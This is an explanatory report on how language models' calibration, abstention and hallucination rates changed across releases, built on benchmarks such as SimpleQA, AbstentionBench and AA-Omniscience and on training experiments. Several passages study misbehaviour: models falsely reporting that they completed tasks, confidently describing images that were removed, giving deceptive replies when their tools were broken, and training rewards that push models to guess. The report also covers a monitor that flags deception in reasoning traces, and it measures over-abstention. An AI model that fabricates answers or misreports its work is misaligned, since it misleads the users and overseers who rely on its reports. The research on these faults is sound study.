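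GPT-3.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so this experiment tested only the effect of a prompt. The first HLE results included models trained to reason, but these results were also inconclusive. OpenAI's o1 had a calibration error 6 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy was also 5 points higher. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model (13.4% against 8.5%), but it was also more overconfident, with a calibration error of 80 against 73. HLE also prompts ordinary models to reason before answering, which makes them harder to compare with reasoning models.

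By 2026, reasoning models differed greatly in calibration. On the original questions in the HLE-Verified test, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 45 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had one of 66, although their accuracy was within 4 points. Both were reasoning models, so other differences in training or design must account for much of that gap.

These tests also measure confidence only in the final answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that an overconfident mistake early in the reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion, and a score for the final answer doesn't show where the problem began. Newer reasoning models have lower calibration errors than the first ones, but comparisons between different products can't establish whether reasoning training caused any of the improvement.

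### Base and post-trained pairs after Llama 2

Researchers can track the effect of post-training more directly in open models, because they can compare the base and finished versions of each generation. Tian and colleagues did this for Llama 2 70B and found that post-training generally made its token probabilities worse, both in ECE and in how well they ranked answers. Stated confidence made up for some of the loss, most clearly on TruthfulQA.

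The penalty persisted in the next generation. In their strictest comparison, Oh and Hwang found it in every model, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-72B. But its size can't be compared with the result for Llama 2 70B, because the two studies used different questions and error measures, and Llama 3 8B is a much smaller model.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review found no calibration results in the reports for Qwen3 or Olmo 3, but outside researchers could compare the published versions of Olmo 3. They would need to give each pair the same questions, read the token probabilities the same way, and repeat the test on earlier Olmo generations. Until someone does that, no one can determine whether the calibration penalty in token probabilities has narrowed or widened since Llama 2.

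## Tests of whether models answer or decline hard questions

Chatbot users seldom ask for a confidence figure, so a model can warn them most clearly by declining to answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that newer models declined questions less often than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead. The study, published in *Nature*, is still the best-known evidence that progress can make hallucination worse, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

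### How wrong answers replaced avoidance

The team tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on five kinds of task. Ten models came from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open family from the BigScience research collaboration. Seventeen were base models and fifteen had been post-trained.

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
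|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Rework supplied text, such as shortening the talks in a schedule | Length of input and output, and how much they differ |

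Zhou and colleagues put the tasks on one scale by asking people how hard the questions looked and converting each task's difficulty measure into the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scored 50, and one 16-letter anagram scored 97.

They put every question to the models in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million replies. Simple automatic rules sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group included refusals, hedges and any other text that didn't amount to an answer.

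Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided answering less often. Avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided slightly more than the model before it, and the decline was less pronounced in the LLaMA family. Zhou and colleagues also calculated wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct, which is equivalent to the conditional hallucination rate, and found that it rose markedly with training compute.

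Errors increased with question difficulty, but avoidance mostly didn't, which made it less useful. Models also made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. Science came closest to being an exception, since GPT-4 was almost perfect there up to medium difficulty.

People didn't reliably catch these errors. In a second human study, participants saw models' replies and marked each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They accepted wrong answers too often to be safe, except on easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. According to Futurism, participants misjudged accuracy between 10% and 40% of the time. Most participants weren't experts, so the result applies better to the general public than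 to specialists checking answers in their own field.

### What the decline in avoidance means

The title attributes the change to both size and tuning, but the two are hard to separate in the GPT family. The four base GPT-3 models differ in size, the next three all have 175 billion parameters but differ in post-training, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and made many more errors. Among the base models, errors also increased with training compute, so both factors seem to contribute.

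A bigger problem is that much of the early models' avoidance was text that happened not to be an answer. A base model asked to add two numbers might continue with another exercise, which protects the user from a false answer but doesn't show that the model knew it couldn't answer. The shift away from such text resembles the one in Ivgi and colleagues' experiments, where small models repeated themselves and larger ones invented new items. When post-trained models did avoid a question, they more often said that they didn't know, although this improvement was inconsistent. The study therefore shows that models learned to produce answers much faster than they learned when to withhold them, not that they lost an ability to recognize their limits.

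Whether this makes a model less reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose an early model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and avoids 50, while its successor gets 50 right, gets 45 wrong and avoids 5. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $L$, the scores are $20 - 30L$ and $50 - 45L$. The successor scores higher only when $L$ is below 2.

Outside experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams, addition or geographical puzzles. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid said the models dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 series worked differently. He tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant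 improvement on those GPT-4 had failed.

Zhou and colleagues defended their choice of tasks by arguing that the tasks cover basic skills with numbers, words and facts, and that the transformations imitate real office work. To address the age of the models they had tested, they separately collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, the o1 models worked for over 100 seconds on very hard problems and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These examples, which the team called anecdotal, show that the failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how often. Developers have since replaced all four models.

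### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Zhou and colleagues' questions all had answers, so a better model could in principle get every one right. There are other questions that a model should decline to answer however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

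The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds: questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing context, unclear intent, subjective answers, or answers that may have changed since training. The researchers made some of these questions by deleting background information from mathematics and science problems. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, including by asking for clarification or answering only in part. A small Llama model classified the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

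The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical cases. Average recall across all the datasets hardly differed between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions with outdated answers.

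Later studies mostly agree that a model's size alone is a poor predictor of how well it abstains. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that neither larger models nor those tuned by reinforcement learning were consistently better at abstaining. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. Larger models abstained more appropriately within the Qwen family, but the pattern didn't hold across families.

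Reasoning training had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary post-trained models they were made from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this much-quoted figure comes from only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models had also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning directly.

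A second experiment compared the Tülu 3 models, which are published versions of Llama 3.1 saved after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention. This fits the theory that training for correct answers discourages models from saying "I don't know".

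The reasoning models often seemed to detect the problem, as their working expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which were still definite and sometimes relied on invented details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose while its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Results for o1 were mixed.

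An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing unwarranted abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions can solve the underlying problem. Still, the result suggests that models can detect more unanswerable questions than they decline by default.

### Results from newer models

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer commercial models on one dataset of each kind from AbstentionBench. Each cell gives recall, then precision (the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted).

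| Why the question is unanswerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100.0%, 88.5% | 95.7%, 91.7% | 82.6%, 86.4% |
| Unclear intent | 100.0%, 78.5% | 84.3%, 87.8% | 96.1%, 98.0% |
| Answer may have changed | 73.2%, 77.4% | 35.7%, 76.9% | 19.6%, 100.0% |
| Missing context | 62.3%, 100.0% | 67.9%, 100.0% | 62.3%, 100.0% |
| False premise | 55.6%, 83.3% | 59.3%, 74.4% | 66.7%, 87.8% |
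| Subjective | 85.7%, 100.0% | 92.9%, 92.9% | 100.0%, 100.0% |

All three models still gave definite answers to about a third or more of the questions with missing context or false premises. The low recall on questions whose answers had changed is harder to interpret. AbstentionBench treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the models tested in 2025. Unless Pan and colleagues updated those labels, a newer model could know the new answer and lose credit for giving it. The samples also seem to have been small. Pan and colleagues' own model had a recall of 92.9% on subjective questions in this comparison and 69.7% in their main results.

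Nonsense questions show larger differences between developers. Arena, a company that compares AI models, wrote the 100 questions in BullshitBench v2, which use real technical terms but make no sense. GPT-4o clearly rejected 12% of them, and GPT-5.4 rejected 48%. Google's models went from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then back to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most families outside Anthropic's, longer reasoning made models worse at detecting nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the replies. The test has no sensible questions, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

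*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) avoids that weakness by pairing each of 30 solvable problems with a flawed version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28 of the flawed problems in three runs, while Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29. In a later run, Opus 5's count fell by more than the spread of its earlier runs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed. A single run can therefore exaggerate or hide a difference between generations.

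### Declining too often

A model can avoid every false answer by declining every question, so tests also need to measure over-abstention, or declining questions the model could have answered. *Know2Guess* (2026) scores this separately from answering questions the model should have declined. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did fairly well on both measures, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and 6% of those it should have answered.

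When one model gives fewer unwarranted answers but more unwarranted abstentions than another, their ranking depends on how each fault is weighted. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 questions about supplied passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude, but also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. Gemini therefore ranks higher unless a false answer counts more than about twice as much as a match. This comparison may overstate Gemini's advantage, because most of Claude's missed matches were answers worded differently from the reference, not abstentions. Fine-tuning three open models reduced both unwarranted answers and unwarranted abstentions, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other.

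In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used paired questions to test for both wrongly answering and wrongly abstaining. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers and included an option to abstain in each question. A second version of each question replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice. Eight current models answered each version three times.

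When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time and the Claude models 36% to 49%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

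Wilcox and colleagues call every abstention in the first version false, but a model that doesn't know an obscure Arctic finding is right to decline. ChatGPT Astra was also the most accurate model when it answered, as one would expect if it declined many questions it would have got wrong. A tester could check this by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

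Combining both faults into one score can also mislead. Let $N_2$ and $N_3$ be the wrong answers and abstentions when the correct option is present, and $N_4$ and $N_5$ the same counts when it is absent. Wilcox and colleagues use

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_5}{N_3 + N_5}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_5}{N_2 + N_4 + N_5}$$

and combine them in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model that always abstained would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. ChatGPT Astra had the highest F1 of the eight models, at 0.62, so declining every question would have beaten them all. The change in abstention between the two versions doesn't have this flaw, because it is zero for a model that always abstains and for one that never does.

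*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that merely offering an "Unknown" option can increase abstention. This could inflate abstention rates in both versions of the Arctic test, but it would affect the difference between them much less.

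## Short factual question benchmarks repeated across releases

Short questions with one known answer make it fairly easy to compare releases, because a tester can ask every new model the same questions and sort the replies into right, wrong and abstained. Results since 2024 show that newer models know far more. Their tendency to guess when they don't know has changed less steadily, sometimes shifting sharply between two releases that knew about the same amount.

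### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,326 questions ask for facts such as who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human annotators had to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and link to a web page supporting that answer. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

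The questions are hard by design. Annotators looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. This filter could have made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for others, but Anthropic's models also scored below 30%.

To check the answers, a third annotator attempted 1,000 randomly chosen questions. About 28 of the resulting disagreements were due to real faults, such as reputable sources that gave different dates, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. A version of ChatGPT grades the replies, marking a wrong answer as wrong even if the model hedges, and "I don't know" as not attempted. When the researchers read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with two of the grades.

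The headline measure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and of accuracy among the questions attempted. With $C$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + C + W}$$

One more guess with a probability $q$ of being right adds, on average, $2q$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $q$ is above $F/2$. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Kalai pointed out this weakness to Wei and colleagues, who suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

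In calibration tests on the same questions, OpenAI's models consistently overstated their confidence, though GPT-4o and o1-preview did so less than their smaller "mini" versions. Across 100 attempts at each question, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy. Its consistency was therefore a better guide to accuracy than the confidence it stated.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

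A year later, researchers at Google published *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. They found that the original had wrong reference answers, unbalanced topics and a lot of repetition. For example, 119 questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Nearly a third of all the original's questions ask for a date, so a model that was bad at dates would look less accurate overall than it was.

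The team removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and types of answer, and checked conflicting sources. They dropped about 800 questions whose sources came from publishers that restrict AI companies' crawlers. They also set an acceptable range for many numerical answers. The new grader accepts 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, which the original grader rejected because the reference answer was 8,282.

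These corrections made the test easier, so the team favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, and kept 1,000 questions in total. Average scores hardly changed, but GPT-4o and both Claude 4 models lost 3.5 to 4.4 points of F-score, perhaps because the selection had targeted them or a closely related model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both versions, but its lead over GPT-5 was smaller on Google's version.

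The table shows closed-book results from both tests. The last two columns of counts and rates follow from the published figures.

| Model | Test | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 98% |
| o1-preview | SimpleQA | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Opus | SimpleQA | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 51% |
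| GPT-4o | Verified | 34.4% | 3.0% | 62.6% | 95% |
| o3 | Verified | 51.6% | 0.7% | 47.7% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | Verified | 50.9% | 5.4% | 43.7% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 12.5% | 66.1% | 21.4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Verified | 19.2% | 64.5% | 16.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | 55.3% | 1.1% | 43.6% | 98% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, wrong answers on the verified questions fell by 19 percentage points. Most of that drop came from an increase in correct answers, since abstentions rose by only 2.4 points.

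By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on two thirds of the questions, and even on the original set its F-score was only about 23%, compared with 35% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 made by far the fewest errors in the table because it declined so many questions. When it answered, it was right 54% of the time, the same as GPT-5, which answered almost everything.

The accuracy of Google's models has continued to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 55% on the original SimpleQA, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71% in Kalai and colleagues' experiment on scoring rules.

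These figures cannot be compared with scores from models that could search. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results when models could use tools, so a high score with search is weak evidence of what a model remembers or whether it guesses.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's benchmark, provides a longer series and penalizes errors. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question is which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, revised or removed ambiguous ones, and kept those that were difficult for leading models.

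Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and abstentions and partly correct answers count for nothing. If $a$ is accuracy and $h$ is the conditional hallucination rate, the net score is

$$100 \times \frac{C - W}{N} = 100\,\bigl[a - h(1-a)\bigr]$$

According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro's first result was 54% accuracy with a conditional rate of 88%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of the whole test. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was roughly 13. The article describes the 88% as a share of all answers, which is impossible when 54% were right. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a conditional rate of 58%, so about 33% of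 its answers were wrong and its net score was 10. Gemini scored higher despite giving more wrong answers because it also gave considerably more correct ones.

A model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The questions are also all in English, and they may favor OpenAI's models because GPT-5 wrote them. Training on leaked questions seems to be less of a concern. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original set, but in the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

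### The leaders since November 2025

The next table shows the best result on each measure as the leaderboard stood on five dates.

| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 26% |
| 4 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 25% |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
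| 16 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The March row leaves out two Claude models that Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard showed at 0% at the time. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rate of 48% in Jackson and colleagues' launch results, so the zero is probably a data error.

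Scores from different dates also aren't fully comparable. The listed figures for Gemini 3 Pro moved from 54% and 88% to 56% and 91% by March. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported slightly higher scores after an August update to the grading of several tests, and the November row uses version 1.1, a harder set of 3,000 questions. Such changes could explain differences of two or three points between dates, but the rise in the best net score from 5 to 54 is far too large to be explained this way.

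No model in the table leads on both accuracy and the conditional rate at the same date. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score in Jackson and colleagues' ranking. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives its conditional rate as 86%, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. In Jackson and colleagues' September results, the model with the best conditional rate had only about a billion parameters.

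Google's Gemini 4 models are the first large models with very low rates. Artificial Analysis' own page lists a conditional rate of 4% for Argon and 11% for its successor, Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Carbon first on AA-Omniscience. Google had released both models only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them.

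Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the low figure to Carbon. The figure is close to both Argon's conditional rate and Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the article may have confused the models or the measures. Carbon's net score of 54 and conditional rate of 11% imply about 59% right answers and between 4% and 5% wrong ones. Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must have been below about 49%. It avoided errors partly by not fully answering half the questions.

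The same arithmetic gives very different results for Claude Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was 68% and its net score 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and its conditional rate was roughly 69%. Suppose each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $L$ points. Carbon then scores about $59 - 4.6L$ and Fable 5.1 about $68 - 22L$, so Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. That penalty may be reasonable for someone collecting ideas to check later, but it is too low for someone looking up a drug dose.

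Developers now have a stronger reason to care about the conditional rate. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to how often a model avoids an error when it doesn't know the answer (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). With these weights, guessing would improve the ranking of a model with Carbon's results only if the guess had a better than 58% chance of being right.

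### Knowing more and guessing less

The two trends are clearer within a model family. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' March figures with April figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's accuracy is calculated from its other scores. Words in brackets are settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
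| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 49% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 32% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 45% | 80% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 56% | 38% | 86% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |

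Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer, as The Decoder noted at its release in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, and its 17-point gain in net score came entirely from guessing less. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar gain over Opus 4.6. A drop in guessing without a change in accuracy probably comes from post-training, though neither developer's results prove it.

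Anthropic's small Haiku models are an even clearer example. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered about 17% of the questions correctly, but the conditional rate fell from 78% to 26%. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, however, the conditional rate rose from 29% to 47%, while accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. The additional errors canceled out the additional right answers, so the net score stayed at about zero.

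Guessing has not declined steadily across OpenAI's releases. GPT-5.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 returned to GPT-5's level. Part of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 comes from the effort setting. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 38% and a conditional rate of 61% at medium effort, and 44% and 80% at the highest setting, with almost the same net score. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 is more reliable because both ran at the "high" setting.

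The conditional rate also depends on the test. Claude 3 Haiku's rate was 21% on SimpleQA and 78% on AA-Omniscience, while GPT-4o's was 98% on SimpleQA and between 38% and 59% on AA-Omniscience, depending on the model version. AA-Omniscience's prompt explicitly invites models to abstain, which may explain GPT-4o's lower rate on that test but not Haiku's higher one. A low rate on one benchmark therefore does not show that a model will abstain on different questions or with a different prompt.

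### Size among open models

Among open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family covers the widest range of sizes within a single generation in Jackson and colleagues' March figures.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Error rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 37% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 80% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 80% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 85% |
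| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 89% |

Accuracy rises at every step, and Jackson and colleagues found the same association across open models in general. The conditional rate also rises, by 9 points between the 4-billion-parameter model and the largest. The error rate still falls slightly over that range, because the larger models have fewer questions left to guess at. The smallest model's low rate isn't good evidence of caution, because the model got almost nothing right and many of its replies may have contained no answer, like those of the early base models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

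Training can make a large difference between models of the same size. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a conditional rate of 61%, 21 percentage points below that of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, although its accuracy was also lower, at 11%. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of only 51% at launch and scored above the much larger and newer Kimi K2 models, which had higher accuracy but guessed more often.

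## Reasoning models: reported regressions and training experiments

Newer reasoning models don't always guess less than older ones. In the best-known example, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. The test was PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. TechCrunch first reported the result, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*, and many other outlets followed. Training experiments have since shown how rewarding correct answers can make a model guess more, and how a different reward can make its confidence more accurate.

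### What changed between o1 and o3

OpenAI published accuracy alongside the hallucination rates, as well as results on SimpleQA. In the last two columns below, "hallucinated" is assumed to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions. OpenAI doesn't define the rate precisely, but its SimpleQA figures fit this reading.

| Model | Test | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
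|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | PersonQA | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | PersonQA | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| o1 | SimpleQA | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| o3 | SimpleQA | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. This is consistent with the PersonQA results, where o3 answered 29 more questions out of every 100 than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns none, o3 scores higher than o1 only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points. OpenAI didn't know why o3 made more claims, and it called for more research.

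OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less. Size explains why o4-mini did worse than o3, but not why it did so much worse than o1. The smaller model lacked the right answer to 64% of the questions, compared with 41% for o3, though it guessed slightly less often than o3 when it lacked the answer. If o4-mini had guessed as rarely as o1 in those cases, it would have been wrong on about 19% of the questions instead of 48%.

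o1 is also a reasoning model, and its 16% hallucination rate on PersonQA was lower than the 19% that *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives for GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training. The PersonQA results therefore don't show that reasoning training in general causes hallucination. The evidence is also limited. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, could find no published details of the test, and he found the increase interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

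### Questions about missing images

OpenAI published a second result for o3 in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It had removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's explanation was that reasoning models can learn to lie about completing a task, or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer, because doing so earns rewards in training.

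OpenAI published no missing-image result for a model without reasoning training, so the test can't confirm that explanation. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) provides a closer comparison, although its tests included the images. It compared eight open reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters, hallucinated more on tests of visual perception.

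OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, in which the model earned a reward for admitting that it couldn't finish. Some had broken tools, and others lacked information the user's request depended on, such as an image. The missing-image test therefore closely resembles GPT-5's training, as does a test with broken browsing tools, on which the rate of deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, recall rose only from 44% to 53%.

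OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to look for deception in the models' written reasoning, in conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a separate check, about 81% of the monitor's flags were correct. So the improvement extended beyond the artificial tests, but it was much smaller than the drop from 86.7% to 9%.

### How rewarding correct answers removes abstention

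In ordinary reasoning training, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard question, with one correct guess, ten wrong guesses and five answers of "I don't know". Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1, the correct guess gets a value of +3.87 and each of the other 15 attempts gets −0.26. The 11 guesses total +1.29 and the five abstentions total −1.29, so training pushes the model toward guessing. If no attempt is correct, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect on training. This reward therefore never encourages abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever a guess succeeds.

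Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this effect carries over to questions that have no answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable problems with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the model must find it from the average of the rest. The original version included the detail that the list starts with 1, and without it many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

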